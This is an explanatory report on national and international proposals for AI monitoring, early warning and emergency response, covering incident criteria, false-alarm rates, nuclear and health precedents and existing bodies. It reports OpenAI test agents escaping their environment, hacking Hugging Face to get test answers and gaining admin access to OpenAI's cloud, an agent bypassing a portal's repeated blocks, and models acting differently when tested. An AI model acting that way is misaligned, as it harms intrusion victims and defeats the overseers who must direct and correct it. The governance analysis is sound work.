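# National proposals for international AI safety governance: monitoring, early warning and emergency response

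## Why governments want AI risks watched across borders

International AI safety governance is the agreements, institutions and working arrangements through which governments try to manage dangers from advanced AI that cross borders. The first international texts on AI covered fairness, transparency and accountability in broad terms. By late 2026 several governments wanted something more practical: a way to notice a dangerous AI system or event, tell other countries quickly, and act on the warning. China proposed a system of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Finland and Norway called for an international institution, and the Paris Call was an appeal for testing and incident alerts. The United States argued against global rules and offered narrower arrangements, while developing countries made their own demands.

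### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model may lose the label within a year as more capable ones appear. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks by itself. A person sets a goal, and the agent runs programs, reads the results and tries again until it reaches the goal or gives up, often with little or no human oversight.

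An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or comes close to it. Definitions differ between regimes, including on whether near misses count. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, separates incidents, where harm has occurred, from hazards, where it plausibly could. A duty to report only incidents would leave out an agent that escaped from a test and did no damage. Regimes must also settle how severe an event must be before anyone has to report it.

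Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It can be brief or lasting, and it can happen even if the system has no hostile purpose.

Most of the proposals combine three activities. Technical monitoring means continuously gathering evidence about AI systems from tests, usage records, incident reports or data on compute (the computing power used to train or run AI, counted in arithmetic operations, or FLOP). Early warning means telling those who can act about a danger before it causes serious harm or spreads. Emergency response covers the steps taken once someone has confirmed the warning, such as restricting, patching, withdrawing or shutting down a system. Some proposals add a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a model triggers an agreed duty or meeting. All of them raise the problem of verification, which means having others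 check that a state or company is doing what it promised.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses in software. The models ran as agents in a closed environment without direct internet access. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had left off the safeguards that normally keep its models from high-risk hacking. The agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a large public library of AI models and datasets, where they obtained answers to the test they were taking. OpenAI (2026) attributed the intrusion to a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never intended to release.

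Hugging Face caught and stopped the intrusion. The company's co-founder Thomas Wolf dated it to 11–13 July, according to Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack that an autonomous agent had run from start to finish. The company had told law enforcement but did not know which model was behind the attack. The public found out on 21 July, when OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own.

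Accounts of OpenAI's part in the discovery differ. In its July statement, the company said its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had received an alert. OpenAI's own technical report, published on 26 August, supports the later timing. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company did not know of the breach until a week after it happened.

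The damage was limited, but the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, reached credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. These figures come from OpenAI's technical report, as summarized in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026). Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models and datasets, which is important because developers all over the world build on them. The agents also used accounts belonging to customers of other online services. On 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the incident, agents in OpenAI's test environment gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure.

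Agents had hijacked user accounts at Hugging Face and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026). Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI conceded in its report that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI therefore had evidence for weeks that nobody outside the company had a right to see.

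Some experts objected to headlines that called the agent "rogue". "It's not gone rogue," the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*. He thought the agent did what it was asked to do, and cheated. OpenAI's findings fit that view. In some training runs, its models had received rewards after getting round obstacles by unintended means, which can strengthen the habit. But loss of control does not depend on motive. For several days nobody at OpenAI was directing or correcting the agents at Hugging Face, because nobody at the company knew what they were doing. The loss was temporary, and it happened more because OpenAI didn't notice the agents' activity than because it couldn't stop them, since it was able to deactivate the prototype afterwards.

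Sabin notes that two other American developers, Anthropic and Meta, said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real-world systems during pre-release testing. The breach was fairly easy to classify. *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an entry in the OECD's automated monitor of AI incidents, treats it as direct harm to property and to an organization's assets. Software wrote the entry, and the OECD warns readers not to report such entries as its official view.

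### The Australian disclosure

The second event did less damage but caused more diplomatic trouble. On 23 September 2026, while in New York for the United Nations General Assembly, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorized access to a government web portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to the transcript, Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), on 18 June OpenAI's research team set an internal model to research public spending on medicines. The portal repeatedly blocked the agent's requests, but it found a way round the blocks, read both public and non-public files, and wrote files to an internal server.

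No one in the Australian government noticed the incident. OpenAI reported it to the government on 10 September, twelve weeks later, in an email to a public mailbox. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, passed the message to the national cyber security centre on 15 September. The responsible minister heard at the end of that week, and Albanese heard at the weekend. Officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

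Deputy prime minister Richard Marles described the information the agent accessed as "not particularly sensitive", and the government has since made it public. Albanese said that investigators had found no sign of access to personal information. *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website* (Compton, 2026) reported that OpenAI's own review also found no evidence of access to patient records. The government closed the portal, moved the data to more secure systems and set up a taskforce. Marles said the incident was the first known case of an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to Australian government systems, and he stressed that nobody had asked the agent to do so.

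Albanese complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about both the delay and the manner of the notice. The prime minister's department's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* later reached the same judgment, but it also found fault with Australia's own procedures. These were well tested for malicious attacks, but none was designed to recognize an incident in which a company's research tool broke in without an attacker behind it, so the wider implications did not reach the right people early. A warning system needs recipients who understand the warnings, and this one took five of the thirteen days between OpenAI's email and Albanese's announcement to reach the cyber security centre.

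### Why one state cannot manage this alone

Companies in a few countries, chiefly the United States and China, build nearly all frontier models. Other countries encounter the finished product or, as Australia did, one still under research. Foreign companies therefore hold most of the information these countries would need for a warning. PM&C's reviewers noted that developers are best placed to see what their models can do and how they behave. A government without developers on its soil can secure its own networks and set conditions for companies that want to sell to its citizens, but it cannot enter a laboratory abroad to find out what went wrong in recent tests.

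AI models are used across borders. A model running in an American data center can act on internet-connected computers anywhere, and the same model serves customers in most countries, so a dangerous flaw in it exposes them all. Because a fix by the developer also protects them all, many proposals focus on getting information quickly to and from a handful of companies.

AI models are also hard to control because they can be copied. Training produces a large file of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model. Some companies publish the weights deliberately. When Hugging Face responded to the July breach, it first tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the material because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese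 company Z.ai, on its own machines. An attacker could use such a model with the same freedom from outside control. Once people in many countries have downloaded a model, no government or developer can recall it.

The Hugging Face breach is better evidence for monitoring than for treaties, because it was mainly a matter between companies with large operations in the United States, and American law could in principle have required OpenAI to watch its tests more closely. The Australian case more clearly crossed a border, though the harm was slight and, as Marles said, the information had not been "behind a particularly high fence". Better security at home would have helped in both cases, but national measures could not have obliged a foreign developer, or its government, to say promptly what had happened. Australia can, however, legislate for companies that do business there, and PM&C's reviewers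 recommended that it consider mandatory reporting with fixed deadlines. They also wanted international cooperation on standards and oversight, and they expected more incidents.

### What the different instruments can oblige a state to do

Proposals for cooperation come in several legal forms, and two texts with similar wording can carry very different obligations.

| Instrument | What it consists of | What it can oblige a state to do |
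|---|---|---|
| Declaration | A joint statement of views and aims | Nothing in law; a state that ignores it pays at most in reputation |
| Voluntary commitment | A promise of specific conduct, by states or companies, such as testing models before release | Nothing in law, though outsiders can compare conduct with the promise |
| Network | Regular cooperation between national agencies, which share methods and findings | As a rule nothing; each agency chooses what to share |
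| Bilateral channel | Named contacts in two governments and an understanding of when to use them | Usually nothing enforceable, unless the two governments write a duty to notify into a binding agreement |
| Treaty | A written agreement that states consent to be bound by | Whatever the text requires, such as reporting accidents or admitting inspectors, but only for states that have joined |
| Organization | A standing body with members, staff and a budget, usually founded by treaty | The duties in its founding agreement, plus any decisions which that agreement makes binding |

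Many treaties that a state signs bind it only after ratification, the formal consent that in many countries requires a vote in parliament. Nuclear safety offers a precedent for a binding duty to warn. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, states adopted a convention that obliges its parties to notify others of a nuclear accident whose radiation could cross borders. Founding an organization, even one with a large secretariat, does not by itself create such a duty, and its members may owe little more than their dues.

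The weaker forms are useful because governments can agree on them in weeks and because they can include states that would never accept inspection. They can also become the basis for law, as when a parliament turns a promise that companies have already made into a statute.

### From Bletchley to late 2026

The current diplomacy on AI safety began at the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. They recognized that frontier models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and that many AI risks "are inherently international in nature", but they took on no duty to report or stop anything. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments on managing severe risks, and a group of governments agreed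 to link their national AI safety institutes. The resulting network (the evaluation network, now formally the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science) first met that November. Agreement then became harder, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the statement of the Paris summit in February 2025, where the host had shifted attention from safety towards investment and the public benefits of AI. The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue in August 2025, and India hosted another summit in February 2026. In July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face breach, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. When Albanese made his announcement in New York that September, the heads of major AI companies, including Altman, were also in the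 city asking the United Nations to regulate the technology they were building.

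## How an AI early-warning and response system would work

An early-warning system for AI has seven steps. It starts with a signal that something may be wrong, such as a test result or a report of an intrusion. Staff sort that signal from the many harmless ones (triage), confirm what happened and notify the people who can act. Those people decide on a response and carry it out, and a review afterwards should improve the system. Different organizations control different steps, often in different countries, so a warning can get lost between them even if each does its part well.

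A warning is useful only if it arrives in time:

*time to detect + time to confirm + time to notify + time to decide < time to serious harm*

Triage counts here as part of detection. The response has to fit in the time left over, so meeting the condition by an hour helps little if a software fix takes a week. In the Australian case, detection, notification and confirmation together took 96 days. The same delay after an intrusion into a hospital network or a power company could have been disastrous.

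For some dangers, the time limit for responding is the last moment at which action would still work, which comes well before the harm. For example, a thief who steals a model's weights may not use them for months, but once copies have spread nobody can get them back.

### Signals

Model tests can give the earliest signals, because they can reveal a dangerous ability before anyone has misused it. Developers run most of them, sometimes together with government institutes. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds: question-and-answer tests of dangerous knowledge, multistep tasks for agents, and human uplift studies, which measure how much a model adds to what people could do with other tools. Such tests mostly find dangers testers thought to look for, and the results often stay inside the company. A survey by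 the Chinese social enterprise Concordia AI, which the paper cites, found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of their risk evaluations. Testing can itself be dangerous, as the Hugging Face breach showed.

A developer that runs its model as an online service can search its records of customers' requests for signs of misuse, and OpenAI has stopped scams, influence operations and malware campaigns this way. But a developer has no such records when someone else runs its open-weight model on their own machines. Companies that rent out computing power could also watch for models copying themselves without permission.

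Incident reports from victims, customers and researchers usually come last, after something has gone wrong, but they cover what the developer cannot see. A developer whose weights have been stolen may notice the theft but not the attack that follows, and the victim may not know which model was behind the attack. Hugging Face was in that position for several days. Some harms leave no trace in any developer's systems. Gomez and Machado tested their ideas on real incidents in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* and found that this was true of some state-run influence campaigns, which intelligence services and investigative journalists had uncovered.

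*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a study for the London policy institute Chatham House, suggests that where governments cannot see inside companies, third parties could watch for unusual patterns in how models behave on their public interfaces. The study compares this to the way financial regulators monitor market behavior before they inspect a firm's internal practices, and calls it a stopgap. It would not cover unreleased models like those involved in the Hugging Face and Australian cases.

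### Triage and the criteria for escalation

Triage usually begins with a developer's own safety or security staff, and a national agency may repeat it once a report arrives. Both need to know what counts as an incident, how severe it is and who else might be at risk. Triage fails when the people on duty misjudge a signal they have seen, as OpenAI's staff did on 27 June when they let the test continue.

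For an international system, the main judgment is which incidents other countries need to hear about. Gomez and Machado, working with the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, propose eight criteria, which an assessor would apply in order:

1. AI was a cause of the incident.
2. The incident is within scope, which excludes military use, for example.
3. It meets one of a few immediate triggers, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, unauthorized copying of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control over a model.
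4. The assessor should treat it alone or as part of a pattern of related events.
5. The harm is serious enough on a five-level scale.
6. Containing its spread requires coordination across borders.
7. It has caused irreversible harm with consequences beyond the country affected.
8. It was a near miss that exposed a poorly controlled risk relevant to other developers or countries.

An incident that meets an immediate trigger goes to other governments at once, before anyone has confirmed harm. This is because there is little time to intervene, and no single organization can see the whole path from the first event to the damage. Other incidents can still justify an alert under the later criteria, even if their harm is below the severity threshold.

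The Hugging Face breach would probably have met the trigger for loss of control, since agents were attacking another company without their developer's knowledge. The Australian case is harder to classify because the agent was doing its assigned research but got around repeated blocks to do it. The criteria work only if everyone agrees whether that counts as loss of control. Gomez and Machado acknowledge that definitions are weakest for loss of control, large-scale manipulation and psychological harm.

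Gomez and Machado also compared their criteria with the European Union's AI Act and with SB 53, California's law on frontier models, and found three features that could cause regulators to miss incidents. Some rules apply only once harm is confirmed, but the developer who first notices the danger may never see that harm. Others apply to single incidents, although manipulation may become visible only across many small ones. Some thresholds depend on legal questions that nobody can settle under time pressure, such as whether an event infringed obligations protecting fundamental rights. Gomez and Machado recommend agreeing on measurable substitutes for these questions beforehand and testing them on real cases. To detect patterns across incidents, developers would also have to share data in compatible formats.

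### Why most alerts would be false

Serious incidents are rare, so even an accurate filter would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an international office receives 10,000 reports a year and that 10 of them need international action. Its filter catches 90% of those 10 and wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

- true alerts: 0.90 × 10 = 9
- false alerts: 0.02 × 9,990 ≈ 200
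- chance that a given alert is real: 9 ÷ 209 ≈ 4%

The office would issue about four alerts a week, and only one in 23 would be real. It would also miss one of the ten serious incidents. Catching all ten would barely change the share of alerts that are real, because the false alerts come from the 9,990 harmless reports. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% would help far more, leaving about 10 false alerts alongside the 9 true ones.

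The usual remedy for false alarms is a second check. If independent reviewers with the same accuracy examined all 209 alerts, about 8 true and 4 false ones would remain, so a government receiving an alert could take it seriously. But the system would now miss two of the ten real incidents, and every alert would arrive later. The Arcadia Impact criteria include immediate triggers for cases where the possible harm is extreme, which speed up alerts but allow more false alarms. A graded system could combine the two approaches by sending a quiet notice to technical staff at the first sign and a message to ministers only after the second check.

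### Confirmation and notification

To confirm an incident, investigators need the activity logs, the exact version of the model and an account of what its operators asked it to do. The developer normally holds all of this, so governments depend on its cooperation, as Australia did until OpenAI's technical briefing. Rival governments may also reject each other's findings or suspect a political motive. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend joint investigations that lead to shared public findings. They cite COVID-19, where disputes over the origins of the virus fed political division and conspiracy theories. However, joint investigations take time, and an early message in which the sender states its uncertainty may be more useful than an agreed account weeks later.

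Notification is technically the easiest step, yet it often fails. The sender needs a named contact who is available at any hour, and the message should cover what happened, which systems are at risk and what the recipient should do. OpenAI, for example, wrote to a public mailbox in Australia instead of the right contact. Companies may also stay silent because they fear legal liability, embarrassment or revealing a weakness to attackers. National laws set deadlines for reporting some incidents to domestic authorities, but those authorities do not necessarily have to tell other countries. Rival states would need a separate crisis channel.

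AI developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have agreed to share information about risks and safety with one another. The six members that Zhang and colleagues list are all American, so Chinese developers would not automatically receive a warning shared there.

### Decision and response

A developer that hosts its own model can restrict access within minutes if someone has the authority to order it. A government usually needs a legal power first, and several agencies may claim the right to decide. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend emergency powers that take effect automatically when an event meets a predefined trigger. Officials could then demand data quickly and impose temporary restrictions, under court supervision. National AI safety institutes, most of which do research and give advice, would get a formal role in crises and funding for it.

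The same study recommends drafting international agreements before a crisis occurs. American negotiators had a full draft for cutting hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, years before governments were ready to accept it in the Kigali Amendment of 2016. Negotiators could likewise draft an AI agreement and hold it until governments are ready. The comparison is limited because a draft on AI would have to specify in advance which events count, and Gomez and Machado's work suggests that this is the least understood part.

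Zhang and colleagues offer the most concrete list of measures. They take the four phases that China's Emergency Response Law applies to every kind of emergency and propose AI measures for each. They focus on catastrophes, meaning events that cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage.

| Phase | Proposed measures |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Safety measures tied in advance to capability thresholds; sharing of threats and vulnerabilities among developers; dedicated channels between developers and authorities; standard tests of dangerous capabilities |
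| Monitoring and early warning | Regular testing for dangerous capabilities; continuous monitoring of suspicious requests; cooperation with compute providers to spot models replicating by themselves |
| Response and rescue | Rapid fixes; suspending or restricting access to critically dangerous models, both for the public and inside the company; reports to regulators, the public or both |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigations that look for failures without assigning blame; updated safety policies; regular exercises based on past incidents and near misses |

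The proposal's central recommendation is that developers adopt frontier safety policies, which commit them to specific safeguards if a model reaches a given level of dangerous ability. China already requires providers of many public AI services to register them and pass a security assessment. Under the proposal, registration would also depend on having such a policy and passing tests for catastrophic risks. If a model then reached the dangerous level, the company could decide faster because it would be following a plan it had made calmly in advance.

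Zhang and colleagues concede that these policies are stronger on prevention than on response, and compare their approach to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. Voluntary policies also have a poor record. Eight of the 20 companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had failed to publish the safety framework they promised. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, arguing that one company could not solve a collective problem. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the law should require such policies, but companies would still test their own models and might underreport what they find.

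Restricting access works best when one company controls the model. Google paused its Gemini model's ability to generate images of people in February 2024 after problems with the results. No company can recall open-source software like this, but a government can limit where people use it. When the open-source agent OpenClaw spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026, regulators restricted it at state-owned enterprises and government agencies. China's national computer emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data. Such restrictions protect only the organizations that obey them.

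Wilkinson and colleagues also propose that developers build in "circuit breakers" in advance to interrupt a model when it starts to produce dangerous output, and "kill switches" to shut a system down. They also want rapid-response teams of experts who can work across borders. They think the evaluation network is the most likely to host these teams, starting with allied countries that already share intelligence. Starting with allies would be quicker than setting up a global team, but it would leave out China and most developing countries.

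A good warning can fail at this step even when a fix is ready. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, which locked victims' files and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it exploited in March, but many organizations, including parts of Britain's National Health Service, had not installed it. Some hospital trusts shut down their systems because central advice had not reached them early enough. An independent researcher eventually stopped the spread by registering a web address. Britain strengthened its cyber response afterwards, but little changed internationally, because no institution had jurisdiction or a procedure ready.

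The review should establish how long each step took and why. Reviewers need complete logs and frank testimony, which people are less willing to give if they could be sued or lose their jobs as a result. After the 2026 incidents, OpenAI examined its own conduct and the Australian government examined its own procedures, so each reviewed mainly the steps it controlled. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that the evaluation network or the UN's scientific panel could carry out reviews after an international crisis.

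### How nuclear and health warnings work

Two international systems already oblige states to warn each other. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) administers the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The World Health Organization (WHO) runs the International Health Regulations, whose current version took effect in 2007 and binds nearly every country.

| | Nuclear convention | Health regulations |
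|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty | An accident that has sent, or may send, radioactive material across a border in amounts that could affect another state's safety | An event for which the answer is yes to at least two of four questions: is its impact serious, is it unusual, could it spread internationally, could it lead to travel or trade restrictions? A few diseases, such as smallpox, always count |
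| Deadline | "Forthwith", with no number of hours | 48 hours to assess an urgent report, then 24 hours to notify |
| Who receives the notice | The IAEA and the states that may be affected | WHO |
| If a state stays silent | The IAEA can ask, but the convention sets no deadline for a reply | WHO can use media and other unofficial reports, and the state has 24 hours to give a first reply |
| Penalty for breach | None | None |

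The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and Moscow announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. When the Fukushima plant failed in March 2011, Japan informed the IAEA the same day, but the details came more slowly, and within a week the agency's director general flew to Tokyo to ask for better information. The duty to notify failed more clearly in the autumn of 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe picked up radioactive ruthenium, in amounts too small to threaten health there. Measurements pointed to the southern Urals, but Russia denied any accident and no state ever took responsibility.

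The health regulations have more precise deadlines, and countries have still missed them. On 31 December 2019, WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice on the city health commission's website. It asked China for verification the next day and received a reply on 3 January, later than the rules allow. WHO's emergency committee was divided when it met on 22 and 23 January, and WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January. In the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, the main delay came after notification. WHO heard from Guinea in March but did not declare an emergency until August. Since 2025, the regulations have also included a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency".

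Honest reporting can also harm the country that reports. South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant of the coronavirus on 24 November 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. A country that reports a dangerous AI model might likewise see its companies lose customers abroad. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute much of the failure over COVID-19 to WHO's lack of enforcement powers and to governments that put national interests first. They note that even the recent Pandemic Agreement leaves important commitments non-binding.

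An AI early-warning system could copy the standing contact points, the short decision test and WHO's right to act on unofficial reports. That right is perhaps the most valuable of the three, because a government has less reason to hide an event if it knows others may find out anyway. It would be weaker for AI. Sweden could measure Soviet fallout on its own soil, and a laboratory can identify a virus from a sample, but the best evidence about an AI system is usually in the records of the company that built it. That company would also have to tell its own government before the government could tell anyone else.

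### The encryption warning of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had found them in recent months while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. The weaknesses do not affect the new American "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to withstand future quantum computers.

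The public had first heard three days earlier, on 2 December, when the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the US government's most sensitive networks, which it protects, to "immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum encryption. In a joint statement with two other agencies, the NSA said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies named neither the companies nor the affected algorithms. Anthropic had published unrelated research on post-quantum cryptography two days before, so it was unclear which discovery they meant.

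Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cleared up that confusion on 3 December. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's published work (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. The warning went from the companies to the US government, then to Britain, and then to the public. Neither the companies' statement nor these reports mention the involvement of any international body. Countries without close intelligence ties to the United States may have learned of the problem from the news.

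In some respects the chain worked well. Testers found the weaknesses before any known attack, the companies reported them, and a second government could vouch for the finding without publishing it. The companies withheld their methods to avoid helping attackers. Radiation monitoring rarely faces this constraint, because announcing a leak does not make it worse. The companies also withheld the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot tell how long the government knew before other countries did.

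The public notice was less successful. *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (The Korea Herald, 2026) reports that the three agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", while the NSA separately warned of a "significant threat" to encryption. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts said there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still upgrade quickly. Cryptocurrencies fell sharply. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the coordinated statements of 5 December as an attempt to avoid repeating the chaos of the first announcements.

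Many incident regimes would have missed this event because no AI system had caused harm or escaped, and the companies were deliberately testing what their models could do. Under the Arcadia Impact criteria it would qualify as a near miss at most, although it concerned every country that uses the affected algorithms. A warning system therefore needs a category for dangerous discoveries as well as for incidents. It also needs to cover laboratories in more than one country. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026), researchers in Finland and China credited Chinese models with helping to find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in technologies meant to protect data against future computers.

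More findings may follow. In *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, Constantin (2026) relays an Axios report that AI companies gave the agency this assessment. The response will take years. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027, but Britain has kept its target of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, and US government agencies have until 2035 to finish. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt when they can. Upgrading faster would not protect data they have already copied.

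## The international arrangements that already exist

When Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in widely used encryption, no international body had the job of receiving their warning. Several international arrangements for AI safety already existed, which governments use to review the science, compare test methods and collect promises from companies. The European Union also requires some companies to report serious incidents. Only the last two arrangements in the table create legal duties.

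| Arrangement | Who belongs to it | Main output | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | Annual reports and shorter thematic briefs | None |
| International AI Safety Report | Over 100 experts; 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominate an adviser | Annual review of the science | None |
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN member states, joined by companies, researchers and civil society | A summary by the co-chairs | None |
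| Evaluation network | Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States | Joint tests and advice on testing methods | None |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 20 companies, 16 of them from the start | Each company's own safety framework | None |
| Hiroshima Process reporting framework | The G7 countries, with any developer of advanced AI free to take part | Companies' published answers to a common questionnaire | None |
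| OECD incident work | The OECD's 38 member countries | Definitions, a common report format and a public database | None |
| Council of Europe AI convention | States that ratify it, including states outside Europe | Duties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Binding on states that have ratified |
| EU AI Act | The EU's 27 member states and companies that sell there | Safety and reporting duties for developers | Binding, with fines |

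### Scientific assessment

In February 2026, the UN General Assembly appointed the members of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to three-year terms. The members come from every region, with two each from the United States and China. Their task is to review existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, but the Assembly excluded military AI from their work. UNRIC's *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study* points out that the Panel cannot set rules or enforce standards.

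The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July that made no policy recommendations. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, thought that recommendations would politicize the evidence, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The Panel (2026) has promised its first comprehensive report for 2027.

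In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments can act now on thin evidence or wait for better evidence that may come too late. Several of its findings concern monitoring. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. Some developers hold back models that exceed an internal risk threshold, but nobody outside the company verifies the threshold. Models may also recognize when they are being tested and behave differently. An early-warning system that relied on developers' own results would have all these weaknesses.

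On 21 September, two months after OpenAI acknowledged the Hugging Face breach, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, which examined the breach. The Panel's announcement of the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), lists three conditions that could lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal (one that differs from what people intended), the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. Bengio said all three had now come together in a real system. The brief warns that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can control more capable agents, though it does not predict a severe loss of control.

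The Panel's brief is the closest any international body has come to reviewing an AI incident. It came too late to help anyone respond, but it gave governments without their own experts an assessment not written by OpenAI or the US government. The Panel can also publish more than once a year. It followed with a brief on how countries can build AI capacity in November, according to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*.

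The value of such assessments depends on whether governments trust the people who write them. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, found little in the July report to show how the Panel protects itself from outside influence. The report names the Panel's donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder whose wealth comes from the technology sector) but not how much they gave or on what conditions, and it includes no declarations of members' interests. The Panel's secretariat sits in a UN office that has its own policy mandate. The report also presents a broad consensus, although the Panel's mandate is to document disagreements, and it relies on evidence from developers despite warning about developers assessing themselves. Tucker and colleagues say that none of this proves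 improper influence. One of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, so the criticism does not come from opponents of the idea.

Government influence is a separate worry, and states disagreed about it from the start. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that developing countries wanted governments to have some say in guiding the Panel and a larger role in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Tucker and colleagues asked whether states would filter the Panel's findings, as they do at the UN's climate panel, where governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The September announcement partly answers this by saying that the findings need no UN review or approval. It does not address the questions about money and members' interests.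 The Panel could answer most of those with little effort by publishing a declaration of interests for each member, as the European Medicines Agency does for its experts.

Three of the same critics also objected to the September brief. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the breach was a failure of corporate oversight, for which liability law already offers remedies, and that the Panel wrongly treated it mainly as a failure of the model's alignment. The objection is partly fair. The Panel called the agents' goals the graver concern, though it also said the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. OpenAI's findings support both readings, because its staff let the test continue after an alarm and its training had rewarded models for getting round obstacles. The disagreement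 affects what a warning system should watch. If oversight is the main problem, inspectors should look at how companies run tests, but if it is the models' goals, good procedures may stop working as agents learn to get round them.

The International AI Safety Report covers similar topics with a narrower focus on general-purpose AI. The countries at the Bletchley summit commissioned it, and its second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, appeared in February 2026. The experts had full discretion over the content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), as the Panel's members do. Bengio chairs this report too. Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarized saw growing agreement about AI risks across international meetings, in part because the two reports raise the same issues. That agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had led the two assessments.

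### The Global Dialogue

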